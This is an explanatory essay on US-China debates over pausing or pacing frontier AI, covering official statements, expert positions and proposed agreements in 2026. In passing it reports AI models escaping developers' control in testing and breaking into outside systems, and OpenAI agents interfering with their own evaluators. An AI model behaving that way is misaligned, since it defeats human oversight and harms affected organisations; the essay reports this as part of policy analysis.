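# Would China hold back on AI? Expert views on rival restraint in military and commercial AI

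## Why a rival's restraint matters in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American and Chinese companies lead in building them, and both governments count on them for economic growth and military strength. In 2026, many of the people who build these models warned that AI could advance faster than their ability to keep it safe, and some proposed slowing down. Any such proposal raises the question of whether, if one side slows its AI development for safety, the other will too.

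Restraint, in this debate, means building or deploying something more slowly than one could, or not at all, whether by choice, by agreement or under pressure. China's restraint gets most of the attention because China is the only country besides the United States with "a serious AI sector", in the words of the essay *America First*.

People care about a rival's restraint for two reasons, which they often conflate. The first is power, because a country that slows alone may fall behind. The second is safety. Many researchers fear loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. A system that escaped from a Chinese or American laboratory would not stay within that country's borders. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly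 severe at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked specifically about loss of control (Fortune, 2026).

A large lead weakens only one of the two reasons, the fear of being overtaken. *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could slow down alone, since the argument for needing China's agreement assumes that China would otherwise overtake it. Experts dispute the size of the American lead, though Anthropic, one of the leading US AI companies, calls the democracies' advantage in compute (the computing power, mainly advanced chips, used to train and run AI models) substantial. But slowing down alone would not remove the danger from models that others go on building. That danger may be smaller while those models are weaker, but this would only provide some extra time.

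### Dual use

A technology is dual-use when it serves both civilian and military purposes. Frontier models are more thoroughly dual-use than most such technologies, because a single trained model can serve both purposes, sometimes with little change.

An AI model that can find security flaws in a large program is as valuable to an intruder as it is to the program's owner, who can repair them. Anthropic had such a model in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the model had exposed risks to the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security, and that AI models had become "tools of global and national strategic consequence". The US government appeared to agree. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington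 think tank, officials invoked export rules to take two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme for sifting intelligence and picking out targets, used a commercial model from Anthropic. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI in autonomous kill chains, in which software finds and strikes a target without a human decision, because it judged the model not yet reliable enough. The Pentagon then cancelled the contract and later reached one with OpenAI that allows this use, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Also, a new open letter advocating for pro-human values*.

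A civilian slowdown therefore also affects the military. If American companies hold back next year's general model, the Pentagon has to wait for whatever that model would have added to cyber operations and planning. President Donald Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people treat AI as the technology that determines national security (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

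The size of the military advantage at stake is less clear than this reasoning suggests. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal lead on a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also count. Still, a government that only suspects the advantage is large may be unwilling to risk letting a rival gain it.

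Military restraint also depends on what companies do. Suppose both countries' armed forces promised not to plan attacks with frontier models. Companies in each country would keep improving models capable of doing so, and an army could break its promise by loading one already on a commercial server. Inspecting the software wouldn't reveal the violation, so an inspector would have to watch how officers used it. Open-weight models make restraint even harder to enforce because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters, leaving the developer no way to refuse a military user. The Maven dispute ended similarly within a single country when Anthropic held back and the Pentagon found another supplier.

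### Four kinds of restraint

Arguments about whether China would "hold back" often go wrong because the speakers have different requests in mind. There are at least four such requests, and a government would have to give up much more to meet some than others.

A pause is a temporary stop to the development of more capable models. Companies have paused briefly on their own. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after safety incidents in July 2026, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. A pause between states would be a far bigger undertaking, requiring limits on the size of training runs and some way to track chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported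 that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are consistent if he doubts that anyone can meet the condition.

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, short of stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defines it as companies continuing to train models but taking adequate time to make them safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. This definition leaves a lot open. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, noted that the standard might concern what models can do, how companies allocate computing power, or how they divide resources between running current models and developing new ones. The choice matters a great deal for China, because an equal ceiling on compute would bind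 the country with more chips first, whereas a rule that slowed both countries in proportion would preserve the American lead. Whether China would accept pacing may therefore depend on which standard is proposed.

Limits on particular military uses do not restrict how fast AI is developed. Anthropic's refusals were limits of this type, covering domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their employers to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A person could sign that letter and still want AI to advance as fast as possible. Amodei has proposed a similar rule for states that would require autonomous weapons and the systems that direct them to respond to court orders,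 legislation and senior human overseers.

Proposals to exchange safety information require the least of each country. The Center for American Progress proposed that the two governments open an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings, agree on what counts as a genuine security threat, set up a working group, declare that research on controlling AI should be public, and have their presidents issue a joint statement. The working group would discuss pacing, but none of these measures would itself require anyone to slow down. Reciprocity also matters least for these proposals. The think tank argued that the United States might gain from publishing its research on controlling AI even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use it to make their own models safer.

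A government can accept one of these restraints and reject the others. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei applauded. That same month, the Trump administration and China's foreign ministry each dismissed calls to slow down. The administration was also restricting the release of some American models at home. A claim that China or America "refuses restraint" therefore means little unless it specifies which restraint.

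### How the question became urgent in 2026

Calls to slow AI date back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Minds changed in 2026 because AI was playing a growing part in building its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Quartz (2026) reported. Over the summer, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control during testing and broke into outside organisations' systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading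 advocate of speed, conceded that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", in an interview quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 28 July employees of the main American AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when the blogger thezvi reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 1,324 on 2 August according to Willison (2026), and close to 1,400 by mid-September. According to a tally on the first evening, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories were a small minority of staff, but they included senior figures such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

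The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to use if slowing ever became necessary. The signatories' reason was that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and the whole dispute about China is about this pressure.

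OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but Anthropic expressed more urgency. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Anthropic said its own research already pointed to the need for tools to do this, and later said the industry should adopt a lawful and verifiable way of pacing together "as soon as possible". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained that the wording softened the danger. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and had allowed so many people to sign. If so, the signatures are good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but they provide little evidence of how many signatories would slow down while China did not.

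Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models and that even an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on safety, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three parts. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic committed to do immediately and unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while acknowledging the difficulty of verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement.

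Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as ABC News quoted him. In the same essay, he urged the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling. Within two days, Chinese officials and commentators had seized on his request for China's cooperation alongside measures to slow it down. His own position also invited criticism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably, but also that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. None of this makes the safety argument wrong, but it does make it easier for a rival to read a safety proposal as a plan to stay ahead.

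Whether the worldwide part of the plan could work depends on what China would do, and opinions differ. Some think China will not hold back. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Others think China would slow down on equal terms out of self-interest, since an AI system beyond anyone's control would also threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule. Scott Singer, Leicht's colleague at Carnegie, expects that China's position "may well change" as its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Still others think China would agree only under pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal.

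## The case that China will not hold back

Bessent said at a public event that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress noted that he was due to lead the American delegation to talks with China on AI later that month, ahead of President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States. The day after the event, Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reported his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. A week later, he was open to discussing "shared risks" with Chinese officials, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*.

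These statements are compatible, since a government can discuss dangers with a rival without expecting the rival to stop. But Bessent was talking about a pause, so his remark doesn't settle whether China would accept pacing or limits on particular weapons.

### The argument

Bessent compressed the argument into a sentence. At its strongest, it has four premises:

1. AI may decide the military balance between the great powers.
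2. Beijing has made leadership in AI a national goal.
3. China could promise to slow down and then break the promise in secret.
4. If the United States kept such a promise while China broke it, the United States would lose more than it could later recover.

If all four hold, the United States should not slow down based on a Chinese promise. Even a modest chance of cheating may be too much if the loss would be permanent, so someone can accept this conclusion and still think China would probably keep its word.

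Leaders of all three major military powers have said something close to the first premise. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and Trump has repeatedly said much the same, that the leader in AI "wins". Xi has tied AI to whether China can seize the next scientific and industrial revolution. Accounts of how the advantage would work are harder to find. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, describes a scenario in which Chinese drones take off from a Missouri caravan park and destroy America's B-2 bombers. The vulnerability is real, but Ukraine, which does not lead in frontier AI, struck Russian bombers in much this way in 2025, using small drones hidden in lorries. The premise is more plausible for cyber operations, where the general model itself carries out the task.

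The second premise is true. In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Xi's ambitions have not shrunk since. But a country that wants to lead can still show some restraint. Trump wants American dominance just as openly, yet his administration temporarily pulled Mythos and Fable from the market because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. What Beijing wants to lead in also matters. The Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) devoted an episode to why the two countries' AI strategies differ. If China cares more about using AI across its economy than about building the most capable model first, slower progress at the frontier would hurt it less than Americans assume.

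Secrecy is a more serious problem. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one doing permitted work. Pacing may be even harder to check than a pause, because inspectors would have to judge whether developers were taking enough care. The Soviet Union set a bad precedent when it signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. A Chinese breach might stay secret, whereas an American one would probably leak, given how openly staff at American AI companies argued with their employers and their government in 2026.

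### Aschenbrenner and the loss that cannot be made good

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended in *Situational Awareness*, an influential June 2024 essay series. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less, leading to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. He compared the resulting military advantage to that of the American-led coalition over Iraq in 1991, when a lead of a few decades in sensors, stealth and precision weapons produced a rout. If AI could compress decades of military progress into a year or so, a country that started only months behind might never catch up.

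Aschenbrenner used the same reasoning against treaties. He argued that a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand how much it could gain by reaching superintelligence first. Each side would know that the other could abandon the agreement and race ahead before anyone could respond. He therefore thought an arms-control deal between closely matched rivals would be very unstable.

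He also cared about safety, and he thought a large lead would leave time for it. A country one or two years ahead could use some of that time to make its systems safe, but a two-month lead would be too short. Once America's lead was beyond doubt, he wanted the United States to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up the race.

Two years on, part of Aschenbrenner's account looks stronger, because the recursive self-improvement he relied on is under way. But the comfortable American lead has not appeared. Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by months, as Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, observed in June 2026. So the two countries are in the close race that Aschenbrenner thought most dangerous, and the American lead leaves little time for work on safety.

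Other people assert the premise without offering a mechanism. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that if the Chinese win they will "seize the moment and dominate us", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Exclusive* (2026). The Washington Examiner piece predicts that America would not regain its dominance "in our lifetimes", and concludes that the country can no longer risk even licensing AI companies or checking their models in advance. That conclusion relies heavily on the prediction, and without something like Aschenbrenner's runaway research it is hard to see why a lost lead would be permanent, given that the United States lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons within four years.

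### Drexel's four domains

Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, looks much more closely at where the two governments might cooperate. He chose four domains in which he expected AI to change the world profoundly. For each, he judged how much influence the United States and China have over the outcome and how likely they are to cooperate.

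| Domain | Examples | US and Chinese influence | Potential for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict norms | Autonomous weapons, human judgement in war | Medium | Low |
| State power | Surveillance, censorship, predictive policing | High | Negligible |
| Emerging bioethics | Genetic engineering, embryo selection, military biotechnology | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risks | Loss of control, AI in nuclear, biological and cyber systems | Medium | Medium-low |

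Drexel's reasoning on conflict norms is close to Bessent's. Washington and Beijing both think AI could be decisive in a future war, so neither has much reason to restrict its own military use of it. The two governments have only medium influence over these norms because less advanced countries can easily adapt AI tools for the battlefield and would not be bound by a deal between them.

Drexel saw no incentive for China to cooperate on the use of AI for state power. The Chinese government is by far the largest customer for AI surveillance and control tools, and it exports them. In bioethics, the head start that the United States and China have would let them set the rules for everyone, but Drexel thought their moral outlooks were too far apart for their governments to agree on any.

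Catastrophic risks, the domain that matters most for a slowdown, got the best rating, but Drexel was unenthusiastic even here. He thought American talk of existential danger had backfired, because developing countries suspected that safety rules would keep them from using the technology, and China encouraged the suspicion. He saw the greatest source of danger in China's poor safety culture, a theme of his earlier work with Hannah Kelley on technological disasters. Outcompeting China in spreading AI around the world might therefore do more good than pursuing limited safety agreements.

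Drexel therefore concluded that the United States should extend its lead "to the greatest extent possible". He argued that even near-equal capabilities would be hazardous with an uncooperative China, because each side would lower its standards to keep up with the other. Safety advocates feared such a race, and he replied that it was already under way, with "no better feasible alternatives". He also recommended continued diplomacy on norms for military AI and for AI in nuclear command and, more discreetly, on AI safety.

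The ratings have been fairly accurate forecasts. The two governments have since agreed to or planned two main measures, an alert channel and an exchange of testing practices. Both belong to the domain he rated highest, and neither limits what anyone may build. His claim about safety culture has held up less well. The best-known escapes of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a larger American lead would not have prevented them.

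Drexel's position has changed. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026), he described three ways the rivalry could determine which values AI serves. One side might gain such a large lead that its values spread by default, which he called breakaway dominance. The two countries might compete to export systems with their own values built in. Or shared rules might emerge gradually, as they did for nuclear weapons. He complained that American debate fixates on breakaway dominance. He thought neither side was likely to achieve it, because the race is too close and many researchers now doubt that AI will suddenly leap ahead by improving itself.

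Read alongside the 2025 report, this makes the advice to extend the lead harder to defend. If near-parity with China is hazardous and a decisive lead is unlikely, the United States will probably have to live with near-parity and needs some way to make it less dangerous. The later essay accordingly gives diplomacy more weight. Drexel thinks rules could emerge in areas including autonomous weapons and human gene editing, which fall under two domains whose prospects he had rated "low" a year earlier. He cites the nuclear precedent. Nobody in 1945 could have predicted the non-proliferation treaty, the test bans or the inspections, but Washington and Moscow established them over decades out of self-interest while remaining enemies.

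Drexel does not advocate a slowdown. He calls many proposals for cooperation naive, and says that technologists have thought too much about unrealistic controls for AI that does not yet exist. He wants the United States to design the rules because whoever does so gains prestige and advantage. His doubts about sudden AI self-improvement are also open to challenge. Within a month, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond human understanding or control. If its signatories are right, a small lead could still become decisive, as Aschenbrenner fears, despite Drexel's objection.

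### Refusing, cheating, and complying from behind

People who say that China will not hold back may mean that it would refuse to sign an agreement, that it would sign and then cheat, or that it would comply only while it is behind. Each prediction calls for different evidence and a different policy.

Bessent's September remark is most naturally read as a prediction that China would refuse, and the Center for American Progress read it that way. Drexel made a broader version of the same prediction in 2025, when he wrote of China's "diplomatic intransigence". Amodei is nearly as pessimistic about a joint pause and puts the chances at "very low", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). A prediction of refusal is the easiest kind to check, because a government can make an offer and see how China responds.

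Aschenbrenner comes closest to predicting that China would sign an agreement and cheat. But his argument is about the incentives facing any government in a close race, so it also applies to the United States, and a Chinese strategist could use it to explain why Beijing should not trust Washington. Betz reported Amodei's condition that any freeze be verifiable, which guards against cheating but is not a prediction that China would cheat. Someone who worries only about cheating should favour an agreement with good enough inspection, but inspection does not address the concern that China would refuse to sign.

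Bessent also argues that China cooperates only when it is behind. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, he said China was interested in discussing AI safeguards because America was ahead, according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He repeated the point in June, saying the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", according to an article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). That month he also called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

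Bessent was explaining why China talks. It is doubtful that China would slow down for the same reason, because being behind can also make a country less willing to slow. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write that Washington worries that slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing worries that it would leave China further behind. Much would depend on whether the deal set an equal ceiling or preserved today's gap.

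If Bessent is right about what makes China cooperative, America's lead is a reason to seek an agreement soon, while the lead lasts. In his September remark he concluded only that America must stay ahead, which is compatible with seeking an agreement. America was still ahead at the time, so by his own account the conditions for bargaining were as good as they were likely to get.

Sceptics can easily switch from one prediction to another in the middle of an argument. A sceptic who is told that China might sign an agreement can answer that it would cheat, and when told that inspectors could catch cheating, can answer that China would never let them in. Each answer may be correct, but switching between them whenever evidence counts against one makes the sceptic's view impossible to refute.

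### A prediction that few have tested

The main objection to this case is that the United States has hardly ever asked China whether it would hold back. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials "outright ask" whether China was open to mechanisms for pacing AI development, and thought that not trying would be "far more foolish" than trying and failing.

Washington has offered much less so far. Trump and Xi agreed on an AI alert system at the White House in September, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance a dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. He expected the two sides to compare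 ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. China's willingness to discuss these measures is little evidence of whether it would slow down, since none of them requires it to.

In September, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea of a slowdown. This is only weak evidence that China would refuse one, because Amodei had paired his proposal with chip controls and no government had offered to slow its own companies in return.

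Predicting that China won't hold back can also help make the prediction come true. When an American official announces that China won't pause and America therefore can't, Chinese officials learn that America doesn't intend to slow down. If they fear falling further behind, as Zhang and Du say they do, they have a reason to press on. American officials then see this as confirmation that they were right. This can happen even if neither government is lying or unusually aggressive.

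It is also unclear how much China's answer would matter in Washington. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that in mid-September Trump called the warnings about AI "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world. Someone who believes this has no reason to slow down even if China offers to. The Center for American Progress said that Chinese cooperation might change the American position, or might show that the position never depended on China.

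Those who predict that China will not hold back reply that testing the prediction would be too dangerous. If the United States slowed down to see whether China would follow, and China used the time to overtake it, nobody could repeat the test. With a lead of only months, a breach of an agreement to slow down might erase the lead if it went unnoticed for half a year.

The risk of irreversible loss is a good reason not to slow down before checking that China is doing the same, but a much weaker reason not to propose an agreement. If the offer took effect only once inspectors were in place, the United States would lose none of its lead if China refused, and a refusal would be better evidence of China's intentions than anyone has now. The risk would return after signing, because a breach could go undetected for a time. How long is a technical question that doesn't depend on China's sincerity.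 Amodei warns against the United States delaying alone and gives a joint pause very little chance, but still says "we should try".

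## The case that China would slow down on equal terms

The Chinese Communist Party works hard to prevent any challenge to its rule inside China. An AI system beyond anyone's control might pose such a challenge, and the party could not stop it by arresting someone. Beijing therefore has a selfish reason to accept limits on frontier AI, even without goodwill or trust between the two governments, as long as the same limits bind the United States.

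The Center for American Progress, which made this case in its September report, also thought the Chinese Communist Party probably worries more about American laboratories than Chinese ones. The party believes it has its own companies under control, while an American company under pressure from investors and competitors might rush out something dangerous. Beijing should therefore be keen to learn how Washington plans to prevent that.

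This gives China a good reason to want America to slow down, but a weaker one to slow down itself. If the party thinks the danger comes from companies in California, it would prefer that they slow down while Chinese companies carry on. China would slow down only to get the Americans to do the same, and it won't if they are slowing down anyway. By late 2026, two American companies had slowed down a little without waiting for a Chinese promise. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and that OpenAI had slowed its internal work.

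Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, argued in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that a threat from a Chinese company endangers Beijing just as a threat from an American company endangers Washington. If so, China has a reason to restrain its own developers whatever America does. Equal terms would still matter, because holding back would put China at less of a disadvantage if America did the same.

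### Whether Beijing sees the danger

The Chinese Communist Party would have to believe AI is dangerous before it gave anything up to avoid the danger. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks the party's habits of mind incline it toward that belief. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026, he said he could think of no regime more given to planning for catastrophe. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, replied that the party's paranoia is mostly about the United States. Leaders who plan for the worst might therefore plan for American domination through AI, and race harder to develop it themselves.

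Sheehan asked people involved in a 2025 Chinese framework on AI risk what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They told him the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. A year later, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, still found regulators mainly concerned with politically sensitive content. It judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far and that joint work against criminals and terrorists had better prospects. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, also ranked misuse by such groups as the most promising place to start.

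Official language has since become more alarmed. In November the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

American conduct may also affect whether Chinese leaders fear AI itself or the United States more, and so whether their desire to preserve the regime pushes them towards restraint or away from it. Brundage and Werner (2025) argued in *America First Meets Safety First* that Chinese leaders would have more room for caution if Washington assured them that it did not intend to use AI to undermine their rule. If they came to see American AI as a threat to the party's survival, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war.

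### What American visitors heard

In late April 2026, shortly before Trump's summit with Xi, Beall spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing with two other Americans, Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who had served on the National Security Council staff, and Karson Elmgren, a researcher on China and AI. They went to argue that loss of control threatens both countries. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) recounts that Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint, Elmgren explained how layers of monitoring could keep complex systems in check, and Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs of trouble. They spoke at two forums and had some of their most substantive conversations in hallways and over meals. They came home convinced there was a basis for structured dialogue, but reported no Chinese commitments.

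Beall writes in his own column that he met Chinese party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists, who knew American policy well enough to name bills by their sponsors. They always complained first about export controls, then about limits on renting computing power remotely, and then about the blacklisting of Chinese companies. After that, they asked to shift the conversation from competition to "managed risk".

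In one less smooth exchange, Beall remarked that after the Cuban Missile Crisis the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade to build towards nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," his counterpart replied. Arms control did not bring down the Soviet Union, but a Chinese official may still associate the Cold War precedent with the Soviet collapse, while Americans tend to remember two enemies managing a shared danger. A party determined to avoid the same fate may be wary of any arrangement that resembles the Soviet one.

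Beall went as a sceptic of broad cooperation and came back wanting a "competition floor", above which America would compete as hard as it could and tighten export controls. Below it, the two governments would coordinate on the weaponisation of AI and on runaway systems. He thought American pressure had made China interested, and that the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had failed because Washington had no leverage. But Washington had been restricting China's access to chips since 2022, so a lack of leverage can't be the whole explanation. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Christina Knight and Scott Singer argued that the talks failed because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who were more interested in chip controls.

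There are good reasons to discount what visitors hear. Chinese experts who discuss loss of control with Americans probably care about it more than their colleagues do, they know what their guests hope to hear, and none of them commands the PLA. Sheehan said on ChinaTalk that people who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy had brought back contradictory accounts of its reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model. Some officials dismissed it as one more cyber tool, while others seemed shaken. Visitors' impressions may therefore depend on which office they visited. *MAD problem* reports that participants in unofficial dialogues have also complained that the technical experts they need are often absent.

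Those who value these contacts reply that nobody should treat them as promises. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, wrote that Americans cannot take a Chinese official's word that Beijing is testing for a given risk, but can usually tell from a conversation whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. This is evidence of understanding rather than intent, and he would combine it with a cool analysis of China's interests. Contacts can also lay the groundwork for later agreements. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) found that earlier engagement had helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on sharing nuclear safety technology, while a lack of engagement had hindered such efforts with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances there tended to favour sharing.

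Knight and Singer would bring in researchers who are outside government but close to it, such as those at Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute. This would improve the conversation but wouldn't solve the problem of authority, since the PLA answers to the party and Xi heads both. Only an approach at the top can meet that part of the objection, and there has been one on military AI. In November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement would not slow either army's development of AI.

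### Deals that do not need trust

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that roughly matched some of the best American ones at reasoning. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the release was a reason for the two countries to cooperate, though many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder.

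They imagined a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at the starting line, should run. But if both are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should cancel it, because each has a serious chance of being shot. Likewise, the closer America and China are in AI, the more each has to fear from losing and the better a truce looks.

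Goldstein and Salib considered the objection that AI, unlike a footrace, has no finish line, and that the rewards may grow faster than the lead. A country whose AI is 5 percent better might gain 5 percent more of the world economy, while one whose AI is 10 percent better might gain 20 percent. They replied that such rewards make racing most worthwhile for a country already far ahead and least worthwhile for two countries that are level, because the first small gains bring little and the rival can match them.

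The reasoning is sound, but it makes the case for a truce depend on how close the race is. An American who believes the United States has a large lead can accept every step of the argument and still want to race. The case also depends on the assumption that the loser would not survive. Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to believe that superintelligence would let China disarm the United States. If losing is survivable, both countries have less reason either to race or to make concessions for a truce.

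As an alternative to racing, Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint laboratory run by an American and a Chinese chief executive. The two countries would share control and tax revenue equally and get the most powerful systems at the same time. As long as the joint laboratory stayed ahead of all others, neither government would need to know much about the rest of the other's AI industry. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, developed the idea under the name OpenSeek, with one base model and a separate version for each country. To keep the laboratory ahead, both governments would have to put their AI investment into it, which would be difficult because each wants its own companies to lead.

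Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, asked for much less. Wagman (2026) argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments will not agree on censorship, surveillance or military use, but that neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. She proposed that they agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a general speed limit. These signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. When the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before anyone reached it. She accepted that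 no inspection is perfect, but argued that cheating only has to be likely enough to be discovered, and damaging enough to the cheater when it is, to make keeping the agreement the better choice.

There is some sign that Chinese advisers would accept restrictions triggered by dangerous capabilities more readily than a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," he said, according to Faisal. But he would allow restrictions on systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own objectives, which are close to the capabilities that worry Wagman. Some of her warning signs have already appeared. AI is doing a growing share of AI research, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. Negotiators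 would therefore have to set the thresholds above today's level, or the restrictions would take effect as soon as the agreement was signed.

In a post before the September talks, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, had called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress built its five proposals around that phrase. Besides the red phone and the open publication of research on controlling AI, it wanted a shared definition of a genuine security threat, which would start narrow and later determine when both governments should begin pacing. It proposed a working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations, which would also examine a Chinese suggestion of joint testing and possible regulation of the most harmful capabilities. It also wanted Trump and Xi to commit in their joint statement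 to discussing pacing.

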